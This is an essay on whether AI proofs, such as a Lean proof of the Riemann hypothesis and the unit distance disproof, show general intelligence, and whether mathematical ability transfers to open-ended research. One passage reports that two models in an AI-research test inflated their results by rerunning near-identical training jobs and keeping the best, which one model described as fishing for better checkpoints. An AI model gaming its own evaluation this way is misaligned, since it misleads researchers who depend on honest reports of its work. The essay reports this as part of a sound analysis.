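| A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with human help allowed | Alpöge and Claude | Met |
| A proof of the Riemann hypothesis by AI alone | Alpöge and Claude | Unmet |
| Szegedy: learning to reason in virtually any area of mathematics | The October release; the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Disputed |
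| A valuable new concept that originates with the machine | Unit distance; Riemann hypothesis | Disputed |
| Riehl: a proof in both ordinary language and Lean, with experts vetting each | Riemann hypothesis | Unmet |
| Hassabis: general relativity from the knowledge of 1911 | Small models trained on old texts | Unmet |
| Amodei: proving unsolved theorems, as one item on a list | Unit distance; the October release | Met for this item; disputed for the list as a whole |

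## Whether a correct proof is enough

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, but many mathematicians don't think that producing correct proofs is the same as doing mathematics. If they are right, a machine that only proves theorems has not passed the test. Their objection has three versions, which are easy to run together:

- A proof has to give people understanding.
- The machine has to understand the proof.
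- The machine has to pose questions or invent concepts, as well as answering questions that people have posed.

### Understanding for people

In a 1994 essay, William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal for his work in geometry, gave the classic statement of the view that mathematics exists to produce understanding. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, recounts that Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems. Tao quotes Thurston's answer that mathematicians are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". In his view, they succeed if their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics. Because Thurston's quota includes definitions, a machine that produced new definitions nobody could use would also fall short of his standard.

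David Bessis, who left research mathematics to found a machine-learning company, describes one of his own theorems in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). The proof took only a few pages once the preliminaries were in place, and those were mostly classic papers rewritten with slightly more general axioms. The hard part was sensing that a theorem like this should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He later used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture. The result made his reputation, although he thinks the definitions were the better work.

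Bessis contrasts "official math", the deduction of theorems from axioms, with "secret math", the intuition people use to understand official math and extend it. Mathematicians award jobs and prestige for official math, so AI could ruin the profession while barely affecting what Bessis considers its real work. He admits that research doesn't always fit this account. In the Robbins problem, the definitions and the question were ready for 60 years, but people couldn't find a proof.

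In a declaration published on 11 September 2026, twenty-five Fields medalists accepted that language models can solve major problems in many fields (reprinted in Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). But they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*). The signatories included Pierre Deligne, who had said in 1993 that he believed a proof if he understood it.

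第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) summarizes the medalists' argument that famous problems served as landmarks because whoever solved one had usually found a new method or concept. Other mathematicians then simplified it, sometimes over decades, until students could learn it. The medalists argue that companies that measure AI by the problems it solves can get answers without finding new methods or concepts, or making them easier to learn. They add that even a correct and original idea from an AI will not come alive unless mathematicians develop it.

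This is a good argument about evidence. A proof used to indicate understanding because people could hardly produce one without it, and that may not be true of machines. But the declaration is mainly about what is good for mathematics, so a medalist could sign it and also believe that AGI had arrived.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but predicts that the medalists' objections "will not age well". He argues in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that standards of understanding, and even of proof, have changed before, for instance when mathematicians began using computers to help with proofs. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) also describes earlier adaptations, which moved mathematics closer to the natural sciences, where people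 accept well-run experiments as well as theoretical arguments.

### Is an unreadable proof a proof?

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further than the medalists and deny that the Riemann code is a proof in the full sense. They argue that proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians trust each other about fields they don't know, but in principle any of them could check. That requires a proof that people can understand and share. A computer can check a formal proof that nobody understands, but then people have to trust the computer.

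De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that ordinary proofs are full of gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. The usual explanation is that these proofs still establish their theorems because somebody could, in principle, turn them into formal ones. This is awkward for their view, because if ordinary proofs get their authority from the possibility of formal ones, it seems odd to deny that an actual formal proof is a proof. They can reply, correctly, that people want more from a proof than certainty, but certainty is still very valuable.

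On the day Alpöge released his code, a human attempt at the same problem also appeared online, a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that within hours readers using AI models had found problems in the draft. Alpöge's Lean code proves the hypothesis, even though nobody can explain the code yet. People could read and share Masullo's draft, but it doesn't prove the hypothesis if the problems are real and nobody can fix them.

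Some human proofs are also very hard to read. Nguyen points out that the classification of finite simple groups runs to well over 10,000 pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored his argument, which had a gap, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages.

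But the Riemann proof differs from the classification because nobody understood the whole of it when it appeared, whereas each part of the classification has had at least one person who understood it and could be asked about it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

A proof that no one understands at first may become understandable later. In March 2026 Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was not very worried about an incomprehensible proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the proof assistant Lean breaks a proof into lemmas that people can study one at a time. He imagined whole professions of mathematicians who would take a giant Lean proof and try removing parts of it to find a more elegant one.

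Suppose they succeed, and number theorists can follow the argument by next year. De Toffoli and Duede could then accept it as a proof in the full sense, but that would not change how intelligent Claude was in November 2026. So whether people understand a proof is evidence of its value to them, not of its author's intelligence. Similarly, we can infer little about Ruffini's ability from how few people read him.

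Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, reports that in early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to pay its million-dollar prize for the proof, because it wrote the rules before anyone had AI in mind.

Intelligibility would bear on Claude's intelligence if Claude were unable to explain the proof. That is a question about the machine's own understanding.

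### Understanding in the machine

Nobody can directly observe understanding in a person or a machine. Turing noted in 1950 that examiners use an oral exam to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". They ask the student to explain an idea, simplify it, or use it on an unfamiliar problem. A machine can attempt the same tasks. The results won't settle whether it consciously experiences understanding, but most definitions of AGI require only abilities.

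The models are probably worst at explanation. Tao wrote in August that they write mathematics with nearly flawless grammar, but often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the most original ones. A writer who knew which steps were hard would presumably do the opposite. Human authors tend to leave signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that help the reader see where to slow down. Tao expects the models to improve, but worries that a very polished proof might be easy to read but hard to learn from.

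The most ambitious attempt at explanation so far is probably the guide to the Riemann proof that Rubinstein is writing with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. It grew from 164 pages to 265 in a day. But it leaves 13 hypotheses unproved, and they support its main inequality, the hardest part of the argument. As of that draft, people and models had not explained why the theorem is true.

The record on simplification is better. Claude helped Sernau and colleagues cut the Riemann proof to a small fraction of its original length. Some of that was probably easy, since Landymore reports that Alpöge had bet that most of his version was unnecessary. People simplified the unit distance proof. The model's construction needed a suitably large number of primes to factor in a special way in each of its number systems. After reading it, Will Sawin saw that one prime was enough. *Remarks on the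 disproof of the unit distance conjecture* describes the model's version as, in retrospect, "unnecessarily subtle", though first proofs by people are often clumsy too.

Tao's main complaint in March was that a model that solves a problem retains nothing from it in the next session and has no new skill to apply to related problems. He compared the models to robots that can repeatedly jump for a ledge and fail, but can't grab a handhold partway up and jump again from there.

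The Riemann proof suggests that this is no longer quite right, at least when a person keeps track. Alpöge and Claude spent about six weeks building one partial result on another. They also found a substitute for the repeated zeros in Stepanov's argument, in a setting where the original idea makes no sense. Alpöge describes the move to chains of theta lifts as joint, and credits Claude with suggesting the length of the chain. An examiner would hope to see an old idea adapted like this, though the adaptation was not Claude's work alone. The proof also doesn't resolve Tao's point about memory, because a later session can build on this work only if it has the notes or the finished proof.

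In its reasoning about unit distances, before it turned to number fields, the model wrote that the best arrangements of points can in principle be described by algebraic numbers, perhaps of enormous degree. It then suggested that the enormous degree might be a source of counterexamples and "not just an annoyance". This is a reason for trying an idea before knowing whether it will work. In an interview with Epoch AI early in 2026, Daniel Litt said that mathematicians develop "philosophies or analogies", which he had not seen the models do. He immediately wondered whether these were more than compressed versions of ideas people had absorbed. The remark about enormous degree looks like a small example of what Litt had in mind.

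If the models understand mathematics, they may understand it differently from people. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) used the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* to compare which earlier results AI and human proofs rely on. Separate AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as closely as they resembled the human ones, and this held across several models. AI and human proofs were more likely to differ on propositions with more complex proofs. Unfamiliar proofs are harder for people to follow, but they don't imply that the model lacks understanding.

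### How original was the unit distance proof?

A machine that could prove and explain every theorem it was given might still not meet the demand for new questions and concepts. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) uses Turing's 1936 paper on computation as an example. Before Turing could prove anything about what mechanical procedures can do, he had to notice that a clerk following a rulebook could be treated as a mathematical object. Checking the finished proof would not test whether a machine could take that step.

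However, Turing was trying to answer a question that other people had posed. Answering a hard enough question can require inventing a concept, so a proof that nobody could have found with the old concepts can be evidence of concept formation. In the *Remarks*, nine mathematicians gave rather different assessments of how much of the unit distance proof was original.

Arul Shankar was the most generous, calling the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious, and concluding that AI models can have original ideas and carry them out. Noga Alon called it an outstanding achievement that used sophisticated tools elegantly and cleverly, and succeeded where many excellent researchers had failed. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample and thought of using number systems of increasing degree, but found the prospect "very scary". He said he would accept the paper for any journal, and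 warned that it is always tempting to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

Litt found the solution clever and natural, and said it was the first result an AI had produced by itself that excited him for its own sake. But he compared it to a few other well-known problems that were solved by a short, clever argument without a new theory. Victor Wang pointed out that sequences of objects of increasing degree had already been decisive elsewhere in number theory, and took the result as a reminder of their power.

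Sawin explained why people had missed the idea. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one number system and let the set of points grow. This gives essentially Erdős's bound whichever system one picks, so nothing suggests trying a whole sequence of systems.

Thomas Bloom considered the construction a natural, though highly nontrivial, generalization of Erdős's. He asked himself whether it taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered with "a moderated yes". He thought it showed that number theory is more relevant to such questions than people suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood thought it a beautiful application of number theory, but she believed that if the same kinds of experts had spent as long looking for a counterexample as they spent studying this one, they would have found it. She also criticized the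 AI's paper for not citing closely related earlier work.

Wood may be right, but telling the experts to look for a counterexample would already have been a valuable hint. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. His proposed measure of a proof's complexity, "modulo experts", depends on the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest adequate hints take *k* bits, and the expert then needs time *t* to finish, the difficulty is roughly

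2^*k* + *t*,

because an expert with no hints could try all 2^*k* possible sequences of that length. Ten bits would mean 1,024 sequences, and 30 bits more than a billion. Gowers would also count a surprising hint as longer than it looks.

The hint "look for a counterexample" might take only one bit, or somewhat more if its surprise is counted. Another hint would be to try number systems of increasing degree. Gowers stressed that he was speculating, but he guessed that the hints would be fairly short in total, and that the proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz of a closely related conjecture would need many more because it involved several surprising ideas. He would still have recommended the AI's paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

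Gowers had also found it easy to imagine a machine reaching a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* reports that OpenAI's model solved the problem about half the time when given the most computing power, so the success was not a fluke. It adds that GPT-5.5, then publicly available, could solve the problem with a small hint.

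None of the nine said the model had invented a new mathematical concept. They mostly described it as combining existing ideas in a way nobody had managed before. Mathematicians count that as original in each other's work, and most good papers do no more, but Bessis did something different with his definitions.

### New ideas in the Riemann proof

Mathematicians expected more from the Riemann hypothesis than a correct proof. Tao said in March that they prized it partly because a proof seemed to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A new connection would be enough, though people tend to remember only the part about new mathematics.

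The October proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8 made new connections between known ideas but, Quanta Magazine reports, introduced no new concepts, contrary to long-standing expectations. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly relied on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Maksym Radziwiłł, another number theorist whose work it used, said that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker result. So a machine obtained much of what people wanted from the hypothesis without the new mathematics they thought it would take.

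Less is known about the full proof. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* lists Galois representations and Iwasawa theory, both well-established, among the proof's tools. The use of a very long chain of theta lifts in place of repeated zeros looks new, as do some ideas from the simplified setting that Alpöge started with.

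On this evidence, the proof contains at least one new connection, but it is too early to say whether it contains a new type of mathematics. The distinction may not be sharp. Litt told Epoch AI that a new technique is arguably 100 different things put together.

The code could also contain an important concept that nobody recognizes. Patel asked Tao how anyone would notice an idea like Descartes's coordinates, which joined algebra to geometry but would look unremarkable in Lean. Tao answered that a reader can go through the lemmas, set aside those that look standard, and closely examine any unfamiliar one that much of the proof depends on. This should reveal which ideas matter to the proof, but people or machines will have to try using them elsewhere to find out whether they matter beyond it.

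### Questions and concepts from machines

Machines have produced some fruitful conjectures. Conjectures from the program Graffiti led to more than 60 papers, and another program, AM, came up with a topic that its programmer went on to study. In 2021 DeepMind trained a neural network to predict one property of a knot from several others. The pattern it found led mathematicians at Oxford to a conjecture, which they corrected and then proved. But people chose the properties and wrote the conjecture.

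Claude's August theorem about the zeta function is the best recent example of a language model arriving at a statement nobody had asked it for. Anthropic describes the theorem as an extension of other mathematicians' ideas. Claude therefore found a new result related to an old question, which falls somewhat short of opening a new line of research.

The evidence on definitions is weaker still. AI systems have written thousands of definitions in Lean, but those for the classification of finite simple groups, for example, put existing concepts into code. There is no clear case yet of a language model inventing a concept that mathematicians have adopted and built a theory on. But a good concept can take years to catch on, and the strongest models are only months old, so the lack of a clear case is little evidence of what they can do.

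Progress may be slower in making conjectures than in proving theorems because conjectures are hard to score. Carl Friedrich Gauss counted primes and guessed that the number of them up to *x* is roughly *x* divided by its natural logarithm. For *x* = 10,000, the formula gives 1,086, but there are 1,229 primes. A program can generate any number of formulas that fit the data about that well. Nobody proved Gauss's conjecture until 1896, and recognizing that it was worth a century of work took judgment. Tao told Patel that people still have to rely on experts and the test of time to judge whether a conjecture is plausible, and that research on automating this is "all very new science".

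Litt noticed that mathematicians follow their curiosity to a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous results had come from running a model through whole lists of other people's problems. This difference partly reflects what companies have asked the models to do. Gowers guessed in May that AI would soon become very good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

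Until that happens, AI has arguably not matched everything mathematicians do as a group. Requiring it for AGI is harder to justify, because most people never invent a mathematical concept, and most professional mathematicians never invent one that others build a theory on.

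## Whether mathematical ability carries over to other work

Most people who care about AGI want to know whether machines will be able to do work other than mathematics. A machine's proof helps answer that only if the ability that produced it extends beyond mathematics, or if developers can use the same methods to build abilities in other fields.

### Ability and method

In the statement that Mowshowitz reprints, Yudkowsky writes that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". He adds that this unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI.

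After OpenAI released its hundreds of papers in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the new model could be a legitimate step toward AGI, or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data (machine-generated training examples) with "no generality whatsoever". He thought outsiders couldn't tell which, because OpenAI had not described the model's architecture, its training or its failure rate, or whether it wrote each proof in one go or revised it after feedback from Lean. The failure rate has since come out, but it doesn't help predict how the model would do in another field.

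Yudkowsky and Marcus are partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky's claim is about methods, which developers could reuse in any field where a computer can check the answers, even if the model that proved the theorem is useless there. Marcus is asking about the model itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero shows that a method can carry over to other tasks even when the model it produced does not. One training procedure produced superhuman players of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but each game needed its own round of training, and the model trained on chess could not play Go.

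Yudkowsky could be right even if Marcus's worse possibility is true, because a very general method might produce a series of narrow systems. Yudkowsky would have just as much to worry about if one of them were good at AI research. But none of them would be an AGI, and a proof by one of them would be poor evidence that AGI was close. The theorem test is therefore a good test of the system that found the proof only if mathematical ability carries over to other work.

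### Training a model only on mathematics

Researchers can measure transfer by training a model on mathematics alone and testing it on other tasks before and after. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, training Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small model that anyone can download, on about 47,000 mathematics problems.

The researchers trained copies of the model in two ways. With reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when the final answer was right. With supervised fine-tuning, it learned to reproduce a larger model's solutions, excluding any with wrong answers. They fine-tuned two copies this way, one on solutions the larger model produced after reasoning at length and one on solutions it produced with that reasoning switched off.

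They then gave every version twelve tests, four of them in mathematics. Another four needed reasoning about graduate-level science, programming, planning and medicine. The last four needed little reasoning and covered answering questions in a conversation, common sense about time, following instructions and spotting made-up facts. The table gives the average percentage correct in each group.

| Tests | Before training | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, no long reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
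|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

(Two of the averages in the paper, including one of 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, don't match the individual scores, so the table uses recalculated ones.)

A model trained by reinforcement learning and one trained to imitate long reasoning did almost equally well at mathematics. But the model trained by imitation lost more than half its score on non-mathematical tests that need little reasoning, while the model trained by reinforcement learning gained 7.5 points.

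The scores overstate the gain in other reasoning. Much of it comes from the planning test, where the original model scored only 10.7% and every trained version scored at least 65%. Such a large jump under every kind of training suggests that the original model often failed to give its answer in the required form. On the other three reasoning tests, reinforcement learning raised the average from 36.6% to 46.2%, while imitation of long reasoning raised it only to 37.5%. Even with reinforcement learning, the gains were uneven. Programming rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, medicine from 37.6% to 40.2%, and following instructions only from 69.2% to 70.0%.

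Huan and colleagues also calculate a "Transferability Index", which divides the average proportional gain on other tests by the average proportional gain in mathematics. The idea is reasonable, but the plain scores are a better guide because the index gives some odd results. For other reasoning, it is 79.6% for reinforcement learning and 741.5% for the imitator without long reasoning. That imitator learned little mathematics, so its index has a small divisor, and its gain in other reasoning came entirely from the planning test.

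### Why the training method matters

Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of text a model already tends to write. Training by imitation instead pushes the model toward text that another model wrote, which can disrupt behavior unrelated to mathematics.

Huan and colleagues measured the disturbance with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next word the same probability and grows as their probabilities move further apart. On the instruction-following test, the divergence from the original model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 for the imitator without long reasoning. In one example, they asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. After reinforcement learning, the model's choice of word or part-word shifted noticeably from the original's in 14 places. For an imitator it shifted in 158, and many of the new words were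 ones like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful for working out a hard problem but not for writing this email.

The same pattern appeared in a comparison of more than 20 models that other developers had trained to reason. Most of those that did well at mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other work, though models trained by reinforcement learning did better at this than models trained by imitation. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, but it makes it less likely that the experiment's result was a fluke.

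This result is mildly encouraging for the theorem test, because developers train the leading models partly by reward. But a 14-billion-parameter model practicing on problems with short answers is very different from Claude working on the Riemann hypothesis. All eight tests outside mathematics also had answer keys, so the experiment showed transfer from one checkable task to others but did not cover work such as drafting a sick-leave policy.

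### AI research with a score

Yudkowsky's own example, making AI better at making AI, is at least partly checkable, because researchers can measure whether a new training method raises a model's scores. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, without internet access, to invent such a method. Epoch compared the results with a method people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper describing that method.

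On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If, for example, chance alone varies a run's score with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will beat their average by about 1.5 points, though nothing has improved. This method doesn't work with proofs checked in Lean, because Lean gives the same result for a proof every time.

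Epoch also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the human method. Astra scored highest of all, which Epoch attributed largely to memory, but neither model fully solved the task. So the difficulty lay in making the idea work as well as in coming up with it.

This is some evidence against transfer, since models of this generation were already very good at mathematics. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who was talking about what developers could train a model to do. But his phrase "anything you can definitely test" covers tests that take very different amounts of computing time. If a trial of a new training method takes 100 GPU-hours, the whole budget of 3,000 GPU-hours allows only 30 trials, while a model practicing on proofs can make hundreds of attempts at a single statement, each checked in seconds. Training by reward should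 work in both fields, but much more slowly in the one where each test takes longer.

Results were also poor on FrontierML, a set of 25 machine-learning research problems. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell short of the target after 12 hours with powerful GPUs. The models had to design their own experiments and measures of success.

### Everyday work at an AI company

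OpenAI has much more data on how models do at ordinary research jobs, because its staff give them such jobs all day. *Research acceleration* (2026), a report by the company, covers its coding agents, models that can run programs and carry out multi-step jobs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of tasks the agents finished without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

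OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise in the success rate can't be attributed to better models alone. People who learn what an agent is good at will stop giving it tasks it can't do, which would raise the success rate even if the models didn't improve. They might also start giving it harder tasks, which would lower the rate.

Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that nobody could check the work. Engineers can test serving code by running it, timing it and comparing its output with what it should be, while it may take hours or days to find out whether a training run really had a problem. If only checkability mattered, one might therefore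 expect agents to do better on the coding tasks, but those tasks were presumably harder.

OpenAI doesn't regard these agents as replacements for its researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

### Research without a score

No program can mark a whole research project, because much of the work lies in choosing a hypothesis, deciding what evidence would settle it and noticing when an approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on such projects with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked that paper's authors to grade the agent's own paper as they would a conference submission.

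They did this for two papers, one about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them, and one about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. For each, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU time and the open internet. The agents did all the engineering without help. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

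The agents failed even though they proposed ideas much like those the human authors had pursued, and one paper got 3 out of 4 for originality. They dropped these ideas after trying them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished with time left and more than half their model budget unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to use it.

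The agents also received plenty of criticism. Kirgis and colleagues told them to send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Lean identifies the step that failed when it rejects a proof, but a reviewer who says that the data don't support the conclusion leaves the author to work out whether to collect more data, change the question or start again.

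Two papers is a very small sample. An agent with a 30% chance of acceptance each time would have both papers rejected 49% of the time. The very low grades are stronger evidence than the rejections. So is a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding tool, which had nearly all the same failings. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But blind review has problems too. When the conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

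Less ambitious work can be open-ended too. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to see whether they could automate Epoch. Mantell and Stewart (2026) answered "not yet" in *The Epoch Brief*. Someone with taste and experience has to judge this kind of work, as with Simon's sick-leave policy.

### Is the gap growing?

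Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They plausibly attribute this gap to two methods that require a score: training a model against a checker, and having an agent try thousands of changes and keep whichever raises its score.

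The evidence for a gap between models' mathematical ability and their ability at other work is fairly good. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and that summer agents running on other leading models could not write an acceptable conference paper. It is much less clear that the gap is growing. Showing growth would require results from at least two dates for both mathematics and other work, and the shadow evaluations are from a single summer. Models from 2024 might have done even worse on the same two questions. It is also unclear how to compare an improvement from 1 to 2 on a reviewer's scale with progress from olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis.

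Yudkowsky could accept that there is a gap and still worry, since a good deal of AI research is checkable. An essay that accompanied the shadow evaluations, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agrees that making existing systems faster and cheaper is such a task and that agents have made rapid progress on it. But it doubts that this will lead to explosive progress, and appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up one part of a job. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

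1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If agents do half of AI research 100 times faster, the research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If they speed up 90% of it that much, the whole goes about nine times as fast, and at 99%, about 50 times as fast. So the disagreement is largely about how much of AI research people can turn into tasks with a score.

That fraction can change. Choosing an approach to the unit distance conjecture would once have seemed to need a mathematician's judgment, yet a model chose one that worked. Similarly, if experiments were cheap enough, a developer might run all of them instead of relying on a researcher to judge which to run. The essay leaves this question open, and its writers acknowledge that they are known for one side of the debate.

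### Delay or limit

A defender of the theorem test can reply that these weak results are temporary. On this view, mathematics came first because it is easy to check, and other work will follow as models improve. Someone who thinks current methods are limited expects them to keep failing at open-ended work, however good they become at mathematics.

The record of the last few years suggests that ability in other work arrives later than mathematical ability, at least for checkable tasks. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) puts this length at about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours early in 2026. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*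 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Epoch found that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

Forecasters have also predicted progress too late. Mowshowitz notes that a week before the Riemann proof, the forecasting site Metaculus expected one in about 2035. But success can be clearly checked in the proof, the game and most of the tasks with known lengths. These cases show that an AI's failure on a checkable task may not last long, and someone who believes in a limit can accept that.

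Kapoor and colleagues plan to keep repeating the same open-ended test on new models, which could help show which of the two views is right. If the graders' scores rise along with scores on checkable tasks, the weak results of 2026 were a delay. If models keep improving at mathematics and software for years while their research papers still get 1 or 2 out of 6, a limit becomes much more likely, though a longer delay would still be possible.

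METR's figures rose from 30 seconds to 12 hours in four years, which is about ten and a half doublings, or one every four or five months. If a good conference paper takes a person 500 hours, the trend would reach that length after another five or six doublings, around early 2028. Someone who thinks open-ended research is simply a longer task should expect agents to get about half of such papers accepted by then. If nearly all their attempts still fail, the length of the task was not the main obstacle.

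Success by 2028 would not by itself vindicate the theorem test. Companies might pay experts to grade thousands of research projects and train models on the grades, and then little of the improvement would come from mathematics. To measure how much mathematical ability carries over, a developer could take two copies of a strong model, give one of them extra training against a proof checker, and have both write papers for the same panel of graders. This would be Huan and colleagues' experiment without the answer keys. It would be expensive, because an expert would have to spend days on each paper. If the extra training doubled the acceptance rate from 20% to 40%, the developer would need about 80 papers from each copy to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

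## Changing the criterion after it is met

By late 2026 machines had met several of the mathematical criteria that people once linked to general intelligence, but many people still denied that AGI had arrived. Some had claimed only that meeting a criterion was necessary for AGI, so their denial was consistent with what they had said. Others changed their minds about what a great proof would show. Such a change can be a reasonable response to new information or an excuse, and basic probability theory helps to distinguish the two.

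### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck, in *Machines Who Think* (2004), called it an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes and AI researchers are left with only the problems they haven't solved yet. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they call it "just computation". People often quote a shorter version, known as Tesler's theorem: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet."

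McCorduck's version is mostly about what gets called AI. Reading printed text was once a central problem in the field and is now a feature of office software. Brooks's version is about people discounting an achievement once they can explain it. It fits the systems of 2026 less well, because nobody understands in any detail how Claude came up with its part of the Riemann proof. If people discount that proof, it must be for another reason.

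Chess is the usual example. Many people thought that playing it at the highest level required general intelligence, and when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said that it relied on brute force. They were right about Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess. The earlier belief about what chess required was mistaken, and giving it up was not a sign of bias.

The blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known charge against the skeptics in *My Bet*. In his account, somebody releases an impressive AI, and somebody else, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks require true intelligence. A bigger AI then does them, and the skeptics move on to slightly less trivial tasks. Alexander bet against one skeptic, Vitor, who thought truly fixing one such weakness was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a general intelligence.

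In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis "like to break things", and that the real question is what it means that they can. This is a fair reply about the failures, because if an AGI has to be reliable at easy tasks, one failure shows that a system isn't an AGI, regardless of what an earlier system failed at. But the reply doesn't help anyone who said that the earlier task required true intelligence. They claimed that doing the task was sufficient for intelligence, so once a machine does it, they have to accept that the machine is intelligent or admit that they were wrong about the task.

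### Ways to discount a proof

In May 2026, after OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Drozd listed ways people could discount the result, which were to deny it, call it unoriginal, or call it useless. Drozd pointed out that some of these objections contradict each other. For instance, a proof can't be both mistaken and a rehash of what mathematicians already knew to be true. Someone who moves to the next objection whenever one fails probably decided on the conclusion first.

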